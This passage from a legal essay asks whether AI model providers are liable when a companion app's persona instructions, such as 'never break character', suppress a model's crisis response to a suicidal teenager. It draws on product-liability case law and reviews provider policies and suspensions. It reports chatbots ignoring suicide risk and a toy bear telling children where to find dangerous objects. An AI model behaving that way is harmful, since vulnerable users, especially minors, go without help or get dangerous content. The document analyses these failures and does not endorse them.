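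The family might not need to argue about the persona. If Ember's model already tended to miss indirect signs of suicide risk when the deployer received it, as chatbots often did in the tests by Mock and colleagues, the model was arguably defective in itself, and section 5 does not protect the provider. But if many models share this failure, the provider can argue that no one yet knows how to build a better one. To rebut this, the family would want to find a competitor's model that handled the same conversation well.

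### What counts as participating in the design?

The Restatement gives some examples of substantial participation. A supplier might design a part specifically for the finished product, help modify that product to accept the part, or play a substantial role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough. So a provider that publishes a guide to writing system instructions, or answers a deployer's support questions, has probably not participated in the design of the app.

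Fine-tuning services are harder to classify. If the deployer uploads sample conversations and an automated service retrains the model on them, the provider can say that it only built a part to the buyer's specifications. That argument is weaker if the provider's staff helped choose the samples or recommended the settings. The Eighth Circuit also noted that courts have held suppliers liable for parts specially designed for a particular use, such as a valve meant to limit a machine to one cycle at a time. A provider that sold a "companion" version of its model, with ready-made romantic personas and a memory for intimate details, would have trouble presenting it as a general-purpose material.

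In *O'Neil*, the court discussed a California case that illustrates careless participation. A manufacturer custom-built a bin for a particular spot in a factory. The manufacturer's designer visited the site but never noticed the rotating shaft overhead, which later caught a worker's arm while she was cleaning the bin. The appeals court let her claim against the manufacturer proceed. In version D of Ember, engineers who saw the persona but never tested it with a conversation about suicide would be in much the same position as that designer.

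None of these cases involved software, so the answers for Ember below are predictions. They assume the court would treat a model as a product. If it did not, the family would have to rely on negligence, but the courts in *Apperson*, *TMJ Implants* and *O'Neil* rejected the negligence claims for largely the same reasons as the product claims.

| Version of Ember | Was the model defective in itself? | Did the provider substantially participate in the app's design? |
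|---|---|---|
| A: persona on a hosted model | Arguably, if one line of instructions disabled the crisis response | Probably not, if it gave only general guidance |
| B: fine-tuned through the provider's service | Arguably, because the retrained model had no working crisis response when the provider supplied it | Uncertain; depends on how far its staff shaped the training |
| C: downloaded and retrained | Probably not, unless the original model also handled crises badly | No |
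| D: integrated with the provider's engineers | Arguably, if the original safeguard was fragile | Very likely |

Version B is less favourable to the provider than it first appears. Komatsu's press had a working light curtain when Sharp received it, but the retrained Ember model never had a working crisis response, and the provider supplied it in that condition. The provider can still blame the deployer's sample conversations, but it can't say the part was sound on delivery.

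A federal judge has allowed a component-part claim against Google to proceed in *Garcia*, according to the lawyers Edwards, Saxon and Harmon in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025). Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, suggests that suppliers could protect themselves by making safety tests or content filters a condition of using their models. But this could discourage providers from checking their customers' apps, because a provider that looks closely might seem more involved in designing them than one that doesn't. Courts could avoid penalizing careful providers by treating safety conditions like technical advice and holding providers liable only if they help design the companion itself.

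### Should general-purpose providers have a shield?

The argument for shielding model providers from liability is largely the same as DuPont's. A provider with thousands of business customers can't become an expert in each of their products, and companion apps may bring in too little money to justify the risk of lawsuits. Providers might respond by refusing to supply any companion apps, including careful ones. Some deployers would then switch to open-weight models, which are harder to keep safe, and some users could end up worse off.

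But a model contributes far more to a companion app than Teflon did to an implant. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials. Ember's model writes every reply the teenager reads, and the family's complaint is mostly about those replies. The deployer's instructions shape the replies, and the app's own features can also cause harm, but a court could not reasonably describe the model as a minor ingredient.

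The argument about expertise also depends on the type of harm. A user who mentions suicide needs much the same response from a homework helper as from a romantic companion, and providers already train and test their models for such conversations. A provider would not have to learn the companion business to take responsibility for that response. But emotional dependence can grow out of features such as log-in rewards, which the deployer designs and the provider may never see. Limited immunity would therefore fit the reasons for the component-part doctrine better than complete immunity. It would protect providers from liability for harm caused by those features, but not for harm caused by crisis responses that fail easily.

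## Is the provider still liable if the app removed the safeguard?

The answer varies by state. American courts have mostly faced this question in lawsuits over industrial machines, after an employer disabled a guard and a worker lost fingers or a hand. Workers' compensation usually bars a suit against the employer, so the worker sues the manufacturer. New York protects manufacturers more than New Jersey does, but New York's courts have added exceptions that matter a good deal for language models.

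### When the buyer cuts a hole in the guard

The leading New York case concerns a plastic-moulding machine made by Reed-Prentice. A safety gate covered the moving parts, and the machine couldn't run while the gate was open. One customer, Plastic Jewel, wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord. The closed gate would have blocked the cord, so the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window. In 1971 the machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for three weeks.

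Reed-Prentice knew about the holes because its representatives had seen them in Plastic Jewel's earlier machines, and it had refused in a letter to change the gate. Robinson's expert described two modifications that would have made bead-making safe, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000. The jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, threw out the verdict. Chief Judge Cooke explained that a manufacturer must sell a product that is safe when it leaves the manufacturer's hands, but is not liable if somebody else then substantially modifies the product and the modification causes the injury, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Otherwise, the court reasoned, a manufacturer would have to track its product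 through every later owner and pay for almost any injury.

This precedent strongly favors model providers. The one dissenting judge argued that Reed-Prentice was negligent in selling a dangerous machine to a customer it knew would misuse it, which he compared to giving a loaded gun to a young boy. He also argued that Reed-Prentice should have warned the workers.

The argument about warnings later succeeded. In 1993 Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his right hand and lower forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder that no longer had its guard. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard but no warning. It then learned that many buyers were removing the guards, and in 1962 it began putting warnings on its grinders. Judge Calabresi set out this history in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998), in which a federal appeals court asked New York's highest court to clarify the law. That court, the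 New York Court of Appeals, held in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998) that a substantial modification can defeat a design claim without defeating a claim for failure to warn. It found that the reasons for not requiring a tamper-proof design are weaker, or absent, when the complaint is about a warning.

Hobart still argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), the Second Circuit judges replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. A new worker might not know that the grinder came with a guard and that he could ask for it. Hobart also objected that nobody had shown that Liriano would have heeded a warning. The judges required Hobart to produce evidence that he would not have, because the lack of such a warning tends to cause this kind of accident. The jury had assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the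 supermarket, and jurors at a partial retrial assigned a third of the fault to Liriano.

Ember's provider could have warned the deployer of the danger and explained how to write the persona without disabling the crisis response. But Ember's 15-year-old user would never see developer documentation, whereas a worker sees the label on a grinder. The Second Circuit's reasoning on causation would also be harder to apply to a psychological injury, which can have many causes.

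### Was the safeguard ever a fixed guard?

Reed-Prentice's gate worked until somebody cut through it. Other guards come off easily or wear out, and New York treats their makers less generously.

In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a heavy roll of paper fell on the driver of a forklift with a removable overhead guard. Calabresi notes that removing the guard made the forklift more useful. The New York Court of Appeals let the driver's claim proceed because a manufacturer can be liable if it purposely built the product to work without the guard.

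The court went further in *Hoover v. New Holland N. Am., Inc.* (2014), in which a 16-year-old girl lost her arm to a tractor-powered digger. The owner had removed the digger's plastic shield and never replaced it, but only after years of contact with the ground had broken it. The companies behind the digger knew that such contact happened but had not tested whether the shield could survive it. Judge Abdus-Salaam explained that the substantial-modification defence protects the seller of an otherwise safe product, so it doesn't automatically defeat a claim that the shield itself was badly designed. The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million. One judge dissented, pointing out that a new shield cost $40 and that the digger carried explicit warnings against running it without one.

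Under these two cases, Ember's provider in version A has a problem whether or not it allowed deployers to switch off the crisis response. If it did, the response was like the forklift's guard, and the provider built the model to work without it. If it didn't, one ordinary line of instructions defeated a safeguard that should have held, much as ordinary digging broke the plastic shield. A provider that publishes a rulebook of hard rules and defaults, as OpenAI does, can't easily avoid saying whether deployers were allowed to switch the response off.

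The provider's best defense is that no model can resist every instruction. Cooke wrote that a manufacturer need not design a product that is impossible to abuse, and a developer who tries dozens of prompts until the crisis messages stop is much like someone cutting through Plexiglas. But "never break character" is a common instruction for a fictional companion, and the developer who wrote it may have wanted an immersive conversation without knowing that the model had a crisis response. Cooke's reasoning about customers who consciously bypass a safety feature doesn't fit that developer well, but his general rule doesn't require proof of intent, so a New York court could still apply it.

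A family would therefore want evidence of how easily the safeguard failed and whether a sturdier one was feasible.

### Which company should have fitted the safety device?

New Jersey's highest court has been less willing to let a manufacturer leave safety to its customer. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp.* (1972), Havir had sold a punch press with no guard over the part that punched the metal, and the press crushed a worker's hand. Havir argued that manufacturers customarily left guards to the buyer, and a New Jersey statute required the factory owner to fit them. Justice Proctor wrote that neither fact necessarily excused Havir. If a finished product needs a safety device and the manufacturer can feasibly install one, it can't escape liability by expecting somebody else to do so. The court ordered a new trial.

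The court did not hold Havir responsible for supplying a gate for every use of the press, agreeing that this would be impractical because the gate might have to change with each job. But Bexiga's expert testified that a device with two buttons, spaced so that the operator needed both hands to start the press, would work whatever the press was making. The judges held that a jury could expect Havir to install that device.

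A basic crisis response in a companion app is more like the two buttons, because every kind of app needs one. Age checks and limits on intimacy are more like the gates, since they depend on the product and its customers.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, offered a more general test in *Verge v. Ford Motor Company* (1978). Ford had supplied the cab and chassis of a garbage truck, and another company had added the compactor. The truck backed into a worker, who argued that it should have had a reversing alarm. The court overturned the verdict against Ford and named three factors for deciding which company should have installed the device:

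- *Trade custom*: at what stage do companies in the industry usually install it?
- *Relative expertise*: which company knows most about the design problem and the available safety techniques?
- *Practicality*: at what stage is installation most feasible?

For Ember, expertise and practicality suggest that the provider should be responsible for the crisis response, because it trained the model and can test a change before releasing it to every customer. The same factors suggest that the deployer should be responsible for age checks and session limits. Custom is harder to judge in such a young industry. Providers do train models to respond to suicidal users, which supports treating that safeguard as their job, but *Bexiga* shows that an industry's custom may itself be careless. The *Verge* factors also helped clear Ford, and a provider whose model goes into thousands of products would compare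 itself to the maker of a chassis.

#### Safeguards the deployer declined

A provider might instead offer a crisis filter as an optional extra. New York's rule for optional safety equipment comes from its Court of Appeals' decision in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). A school bus reversed into a driver in her employer's yard. The employer could have bought an alarm that sounded automatically in reverse, but its president thought the noise would upset the neighbours, so he told his drivers to use the horn. The court ruled for the manufacturer. Under the rule, a manufacturer is not liable for leaving a safety feature optional if the buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows the option exists, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks for its own use.

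The optional-equipment rule can apply even when the injured person did not choose to go without the safety device. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), a small tree entered the open cab of a rented loader and killed the man operating it. The loader did not have an optional protective door. The lower courts had held that the rule could never apply when the buyer was a rental company. The high court disagreed and ordered a new trial for the manufacturer and distributor, reasoning that a rental company may be able to manage the danger by choosing which customers to rent to. The company's staff had testified that they asked customers what they planned to do with a loader.

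If Ember's deployer had declined the provider's crisis filter, the provider could rely on this rule, since many uses of a language model are reasonably safe without one. The condition about the buyer's knowledge would be harder to meet. The bus company's president had over 30 years of experience there, while the developer of Seewa AI built his companion app alone in three weeks. New York courts have also declined to assume that a buyer knew about an option, in a case where an employer testified that he hadn't known a backup alarm was available for his truck. A deployer that admits anyone who ticks a box also manages its customers much less carefully than the rental company said it did.

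### When misuse is foreseeable

New Jersey also departs from *Robinson* on changes made after the sale. In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp.* (1984), Justice Handler considered a die-casting machine that an operator had to start by hand for every cycle. It came without a safety gate or an interlock to cut the power. The employer added a gate and a trip wire that restarted the machine automatically. The machine later closed on a worker's hand while he was clearing a jam, and the trial judge dismissed the claim because the employer had altered the machine so thoroughly.

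The New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for trial. It held that a manufacturer remains liable if a defect in the original design contributed to the accident, even if the product was substantially changed later. The manufacturer can also be liable for the change itself if the change was foreseeable and the manufacturer could have prevented or reduced the danger. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, a change can be reasonably foreseeable even if nobody foresaw that particular change.

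*Soler* differs from *Robinson* in its facts as well as its rule, since Castmaster's machine had no gate when it left the factory, but the two courts would probably still approach Ember differently. In New York, the provider could argue that the persona was a substantial modification and that it doesn't matter whether it was foreseeable. In New Jersey, the family could use that foreseeability against the provider, since anyone who sells a model that can play characters should expect a customer to tell it to stay in character.

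California's rule also favours families. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), an operator was hurt using a high-lift loader, and the trial judge told the jury to consider only whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use. The California Supreme Court held that this was too narrow. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It may also be defective if its design caused the injury and the manufacturer cannot prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test could matter a great deal in a lawsuit over a model, because the provider would have to justify its design with test results that the family has never seen.

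Judges have since considered foreseeable misuse of software in two cases about Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents alleged that the filter encouraged young people to drive dangerously fast and contributed to the crash that killed their sons. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the claim proceed without deciding whether the filter was defective. It held that Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content, did not apply because the parents were suing Snap over its own design.

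In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver who was allegedly using Snapchat's Speed Filter at more than 100 miles an hour hit another car, badly injuring a man in it. A lower court had held that Snap had no duty to design against a driver's intentional misuse. The Georgia Supreme Court reversed, holding that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to reduce foreseeable risks from its design, and that someone else's misuse does not automatically remove that duty. The injured man still had to prove that the design was careless and had caused the crash.

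These rulings make it harder for a software company to argue that design duties belong only to makers of physical goods. But Snap had built both the feature and the app, so neither court had to decide what an upstream supplier owes when its customer changes the software. The rulings are closer precedents for a claim against Ember's deployer than for one against the provider.

### Settings, broken terms and downloaded files

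The provider's liability depends largely on how the deployer made the change. If the deployer used a setting that the provider offers, the change may not count as a modification. System instructions are the normal way to adapt a hosted model, and a company that sells the ability to create a persona can't easily call a persona tampering. In version A, the provider would do better to argue that the persona was a legitimate use and that the deployer should have tested its responses to suicidal users before launch.

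The same argument applies in version B. New York courts have refused to end a case early on grounds of substantial modification where the maker of an industrial baler had encouraged the change, a service platform near the machine's opening. A provider that sells fine-tuning and publishes advice on giving a model a personality has encouraged customers to retrain it. But it hasn't encouraged them to remove the crisis response, and it could defend itself well if it told them to test for that response again after retraining. If it advertised the service for romantic companions and offered no such test, the baler case would help the family.

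If the provider's terms prohibited companion apps, or required every app to keep the crisis response, breaking those terms would be good evidence against the deployer. It would also help the provider to show that the model was never meant to run without the safeguard. But Hobart's knowledge that customers were removing guards helped to support a duty to warn, and in New Jersey even a statute that placed the duty on the buyer did not settle whether Havir was liable. A ban would be a particularly unconvincing defense if the provider could see the prohibited instructions arriving every day and kept charging for the replies.

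Version C is the closest to *Robinson* because the deployer downloaded the model and retrained it, physically changing the product after the provider had given up control. A New York court would probably reject a design claim if the original safeguard was sound. A New Jersey court would ask whether the retraining was foreseeable, which it almost certainly was, and whether the provider could have made the safeguard hard to train away without ruining the model for other uses. The family would need an expert to show that such a design existed when the provider released the files. A failure-to-warn claim is more promising, particularly if the provider knew that ordinary fine-tuning could damage the crisis response and didn't say so in the accompanying instructions.

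In version D, engineers from Ember's provider helped create the dangerous combination before launch, so the provider can't present it as something a customer did later. Reed-Prentice was less involved, since its representatives had only seen the holes in Plastic Jewel's machines.

### A model that stays on the provider's computers

The machine cases rest on the assumption that a manufacturer loses control of a product once it sells it, which is why Cooke measured the manufacturer's duty at the moment of sale. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, so in version A the provider's own system produces the reply that ignores the child's suicidal thoughts. If the provider keeps supplying the app after learning about the problem, a court could reasonably judge its conduct at that point instead of on the day the deployer signed up.

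In *Cover v. Cohen* (1984), which Calabresi discusses, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about dangers it discovers after a sale. But a manufacturer has limited control over machines it has already sold. Hobart began adding warnings within a year of selling the grinder that injured Liriano, yet that grinder still didn't have one 32 years after the sale. A model provider can change a hosted model for many customers within days, or cut off a single customer, as OpenAI did with the maker of the talking bear.

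The loaded-gun argument from the *Robinson* dissent is stronger against Ember's provider than it was against Reed-Prentice, because Reed-Prentice delivered each machine once, while the provider supplies the dangerous service again with every message. But the *Robinson* majority rejected the negligence claim despite much more damaging evidence of what the manufacturer knew, so a family in New York would have to persuade the court that the provider's continuing control justifies a different result. None of these machine cases decided that point.

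The provider's control is also limited because its staff may never read the conversations, and the danger is harder to see. Reed-Prentice's representatives could see the hole in the safety gate on a factory visit, but the persona's effect on Ember may not show until someone in crisis writes to it. If liability depended only on what providers knew, they would have a reason not to look. A better rule would base liability on what a reasonable provider would have found with the instructions it received and the tests it could afford. Simulating a few crisis conversations with an app's instructions is cheap, so a provider that never did this for a customer it knew to be a companion app would have little excuse.

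Closing the deployer's account isn't always the careful response, because users who depend on a companion may be distressed if it suddenly disappears. The provider could first restore the crisis response for that app and give the deployer a short deadline to fix its instructions.

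## Can a provider rely on the app deployer to protect users?

Even if the deployer's changes defeat a design claim against the provider, the provider may still face a claim for failure to warn. It will probably argue that warning users was the deployer's job. American courts sometimes accept this argument under the sophisticated-intermediary doctrine, which lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass warnings on to users if the supplier has good reason to expect the buyer to do so.

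The doctrine grew out of section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). It makes a supplier liable if the supplier knows or should know that a product is likely to be dangerous in use, has no reason to believe that users will realise this, and doesn't take reasonable care to inform them. The plaintiffs' law firm Metzger Law Group stresses that the section itself doesn't exempt suppliers with expert customers. The exemption comes from comment n, an official note on suppliers who inform only the buyer. Such a supplier must show that it had reasonable assurance the information would reach the people whose safety depended on it.

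California's version comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Special Electric, a broker, supplied crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. Johns-Manville made asbestos cement pipe that carried no warning. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled the pipe between 1969 and 1979 and learned in 2011 that he had a fatal cancer. A jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville and 18% on Special Electric, but the trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it didn't need to warn such an expert buyer.

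The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to overturn the verdict. A supplier that uses this defence must prove that it adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn users. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but the evidence did not establish that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and at least one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer. Special Electric also never tried to show that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

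Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the test too lenient. She argued that warning a direct buyer is such a small burden that a supplier shouldn't escape the duty merely because the buyer ought to have known already. Some suppliers win on this defence. In a case under Maryland law, available on Justia, a federal appeals court found the evidence so clear that it upheld a judgment for the supplier, Celanese, despite the jury's verdict.

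*Webb* concerned a raw material, but the law firm Morrison Foerster suggested in *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) that the court's reasoning could cover many component suppliers. A model provider would try to use that argument.

### Expert users, doctors and design claims

Two related defences have similar names. The sophisticated-user defence applies when the injured person is the expert. California's high court accepted it in 2008 against a highly trained air-conditioning technician because his trade had known for decades about the danger that injured him. It would not work against Ember's 15-year-old. The learned-intermediary rule covers prescription drugs and medical devices, where the manufacturer warns the doctor and the doctor advises the patient. But a doctor has a licence, years of training and a duty to each patient, while Ember's deployer may never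 have communicated with the teenager.

None of these defences answers a design claim, because they concern who had the necessary information, and a design claim concerns how the company built the product. If a reasonable provider would have built a crisis response that still works when the model is playing a persona, telling the deployer about the weakness doesn't cure the defect. The newer Restatement also states that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. In *Webb* the jury had rejected the design claim, and the judges expressed no view on that kind of liability. A provider that proves it relied on the deployer would therefore still have to answer the family's design claim.

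### When the buyer is a startup

Johns-Manville had a research department, its own mine and decades of experience with asbestos, but its supplier still couldn't show that Johns-Manville knew about the specific danger. Someone like Seewa AI's lone developer has probably heard that chatbots can mishandle suicidal users, but he may not know that a single instruction, "never break character", can disable the crisis response of the particular model he is renting. A provider would therefore have to warn him about the effect of that instruction.

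A useful warning to the deployer would include how often the model's crisis response failed in the provider's own tests once the model had a strict persona, and how to write a persona that leaves the response working. A list of prohibited uses doesn't provide this. A rule against facilitating self-harm, for example, restricts what the deployer may do but doesn't describe how the model is likely to fail.

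The court in *Webb* discussed a case in which a ski-binding manufacturer reasonably relied on a rental shop to protect skiers. The manufacturer knew that its bindings didn't release properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It told the shop and taught it how to recognise and treat those boots, but didn't warn individual skiers. When a skier was hurt, an appeals court ruled for the manufacturer, largely because the manufacturer had no effective way to reach skiers itself. The shop also had its own legal duty to warn them. A model provider could similarly give deployers a set of crisis conversations for testing their personas before launch, along with instructions for fixing any that fail.

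Whether the provider's reliance was reasonable would then depend on three factors from the Restatement. The first is the gravity of the risk. If a product is extremely dangerous, the supplier may have to do more than warn the buyer, for example by asking how the buyer warns its own customers. A companion app that mishandles a suicidal child is surely close to that dangerous, even if such conversations are a small share of the total.

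The second factor is how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and companion apps look worst on this factor. The court noted that a manufacturer may have an incentive to withhold information that would make its product less attractive. A company that earns its money from users' attachment has a reason not to warn them that they may become dependent on the character, especially if it emails inactive users to say the character misses them. The court judges the supplier by what a reasonable supplier would have known about the buyer, so a provider that asked only for an email address and a credit card can't use its own ignorance as evidence that the deployer seemed reliable.

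The provider can reasonably reply that the deployer has its own legal duty to warn its customers, and the court accepted that people may generally presume that others will obey the law. That reply is fairly strong if the deployer is an established company with safety staff and a record of fixing problems. But the court added that a supplier can't ignore known facts that suggest a substantial risk that the warning will never arrive.

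The last factor is whether the supplier could have warned users directly. Sellers of bulk chemicals often deliver in tank trucks, and a label on a truck won't reach the person who uses the finished product. The provider of a hosted model can reach users directly because its model writes the words they read. It can make the model point to a crisis line in the middle of a conversation, but it can't easily show parents a notice about dependence, since the deployer runs the sign-up page. Relying on the deployer therefore seems much more reasonable for warnings about dependence than for the crisis response.

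In version C, where the deployer downloaded the model, the provider is more like the seller with the tank truck. It can do little more than put a clear warning about retraining next to the files.

### What the providers' rules ask of deployers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm, to exploit people's vulnerabilities, or to get around OpenAI's safeguards. They also prohibit exposing minors to graphic content and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". An app may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials, which is a problem for any companion app with a character called "Therapist". But no rule mentions companion apps or emotional dependence.

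Ember's deployer may not have broken these rules in version A. Continuing the role-play is a terrible response to a suicidal child, but a lawyer could argue that it didn't promote or facilitate suicide. The deployer did disable a safeguard, but through system instructions, which OpenAI invites customers to write. A provider that wants to rely on its rules would do better to state that no persona may suppress the crisis response.

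Companies that build on OpenAI's models accept its services agreement. The May 2025 version makes the customer responsible for everything that happens through its app and solely responsible for judging whether the model's output is appropriate. The customer may not bypass safety measures or let minors use the service without a parent's consent. That implies some way to identify minors, although the clause doesn't describe one.

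In March 2026, OpenAI also released optional safety policies that developers can add to their apps for teenagers. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026), the first set covered topics such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic role-play, and OpenAI described it as a starting point, not a guarantee of safety. Suicide was not among the six topics listed, so the release wouldn't count as a warning about Ember's particular failure.

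OpenAI's rulebook for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), also cautions that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk. That helps OpenAI a little, because it tells deployers they need their own protections. But the warning is far too general to show a small developer how a persona affects the model's response to a user in crisis.

The indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages, mostly protect OpenAI. If a family sued OpenAI over a customer's app, the customer would have to pay OpenAI's damages and lawyers, and the agreement's cap on liability wouldn't limit the amount. OpenAI promises to cover its customers only for claims about intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), that cover doesn't apply to the model's output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. The services agreement also gives whoever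 pays the indemnity control of the legal defence. On paper, a developer with Seewa's revenue of roughly $100 a month could be entitled to run OpenAI's defence in a lawsuit over a child's suicide.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific about emergencies. It lets a deployer give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude should still refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the deployer's instructions. If the model follows that rule reliably, a persona like Ember's can't turn off the crisis response. Anthropic's guidelines also require organisations whose products serve minors to add protections such as age checks, content filters and monitoring. The companies in the ski-rental case divided the work in a similar way, each doing what it was able to do.

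Open-weight licences give the provider much less to enforce. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, allows deployers to retrain the model and requires them to indemnify Meta against other people's claims over their use of it. The accompanying policy prohibits promoting self-harm. It also requires deployers to tell users about the known dangers of the finished system, which explicitly assigns them the duty to warn. Meta would still have to show that it was reasonable to expect an unknown downloader to comply. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short standard licence with no safety rules.

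### Two customers that OpenAI cut off

In 2020 the independent game developer Jason Rohrer used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to build a friendly chatbot called Samantha. His website, Project December, let people create their own characters, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. After the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported this in July 2021, the site became popular and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) recounts that OpenAI instead raised concerns that users could train racist or overtly sexual chatbots, and set conditions that included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI began cutting off his access. He ran Samantha on weaker models for a while before shutting it down.

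OpenAI did this before anyone was known to have been hurt. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mimics Deceased Fiancée, Raising Ethical and Misinformation Concerns* (2021), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records no direct harm. Rohrer thought the intervention absurd. He said that his users were consenting adults, that their conversations were private, and that he didn't want to involve himself in how they used Samantha. Many people would sympathise with him about privacy. But a deployer who says this is in effect telling the provider that he won't supervise anyone, and the provider could hardly claim afterwards to have relied on him to do so.

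At that time OpenAI still reviewed its customers' apps. According to the history at the end of its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their apps in November 2022. It said it would instead monitor for violations using automated and manual methods. The policies in force since November 2026 require prior approval for some uses, including intelligence work, law enforcement and services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for an ordinary companion app.

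The case of FoloToy, which makes the talking bear Kumma, shows how that later system can work. The bear cost $99 and ran on GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*. Researchers at the consumer group PIRG found that it would tell a child where to find dangerous household objects, and that it discussed sexual topics in detail in conversations of up to an hour. By 14 November 2025, OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy said it would withdraw the bear for a safety audit.

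The suspension didn't keep FoloToy's bear off the market for long. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, while Futurism found newer OpenAI models among the options. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, welcomed the companies' response but called it "far from a systemic fix".

Both episodes make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it has no power over its customers' apps. They also suggest that it tended to use that power after outsiders had drawn attention to a product, through a newspaper story in Rohrer's case and a consumer group's tests in FoloToy's. Two cases can't establish how well the monitoring works in general. A provider may suspend many developers without publicity, so a family's lawyers would want its records of suspensions.

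### Do written rules help or hurt the provider?

Rules help a provider show that it relied on the deployer. If Ember's deployer promised in writing to check ages and keep the crisis response working, the provider can point to a definite promise by a company that already had a legal duty to its users. Special Electric had no such promise. The rules would help more if the provider had asked for test results at sign-up and received them.

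The same documents can count against the provider if it didn't act on them. A rule against sexual role-play with minors is good evidence that the provider foresaw minors using its customers' apps. In version A, if an automated check could have flagged "never break character" in a self-described companion app's instructions, a jury might well conclude that the provider had no reasonable basis for trusting the deployer to follow the rules.

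Having no rules doesn't make a provider safer. Without warnings or conditions, it would have to prove that the deployer knew, or should have known, about the specific danger, which is difficult when the deployer is a single inexperienced developer. Rules mostly hurt a provider that publishes them but doesn't enforce them.

A family could also argue that the provider took on a duty by promising to protect people. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, it told Fox Business that its rules for protecting minors apply to every developer and that "we monitor and enforce them" (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). Tort law usually doesn't require a company to protect strangers from harm caused by someone else. But under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that undertakes a service for another, and should recognise that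 the service is needed to protect a third person, must perform it with reasonable care.

Under section 324A, Ember's family would have to show that the provider monitored the app carelessly. They would also have to show that the careless monitoring increased the danger, that the provider had taken over a duty the deployer owed to the user, or that somebody was hurt because the deployer or the user relied on the monitoring. Each of these would be hard to prove. Monitoring that misses a bad app generally doesn't increase the danger. A contract like OpenAI's expressly leaves responsibility with the deployer. And few parents know which company's model is inside their child's app, let alone what that company has promised about it.

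The most plausible basis for holding the provider liable is that the deployer relied on its promise. Suppose Ember's developer had planned to buy a crisis filter, read that the provider monitors every app for harm to minors, and decided that the filter was unnecessary. The promise would then have left the teenager less protected than if the provider had never made it. Emails from the time might prove that the developer relied on it. However, section 324A covers physical harm, so it fits a suicide or self-harm better than a purely psychological injury.

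Courts should be careful with this theory, because if every public commitment to monitor created a duty to every user, providers would have a reason to promise less and perhaps to monitor less. It makes more sense to reserve the theory for specific commitments, such as when a provider tells a deployer it has fixed a faulty crisis response but hasn't.

### Can a contract bind a user who never signed it?

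The agreement between provider and deployer can't take away the teenager's claims, because neither the teenager nor the family agreed to it. A clause that makes the deployer "solely responsible" applies only between the two companies, and so does the indemnity. If the family wins against the provider, the provider must pay and can then try to recover the money from the deployer. The indemnity is worth little if the deployer is insolvent.

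Product law is stricter still. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers don't defeat an otherwise valid claim that a new product injured someone. So if a court treats the model as a product, supplying it "as is" gives the provider little protection against an injured user. If the court treats it as a service, section 18 doesn't apply, but the family still hasn't signed the provider's contract.

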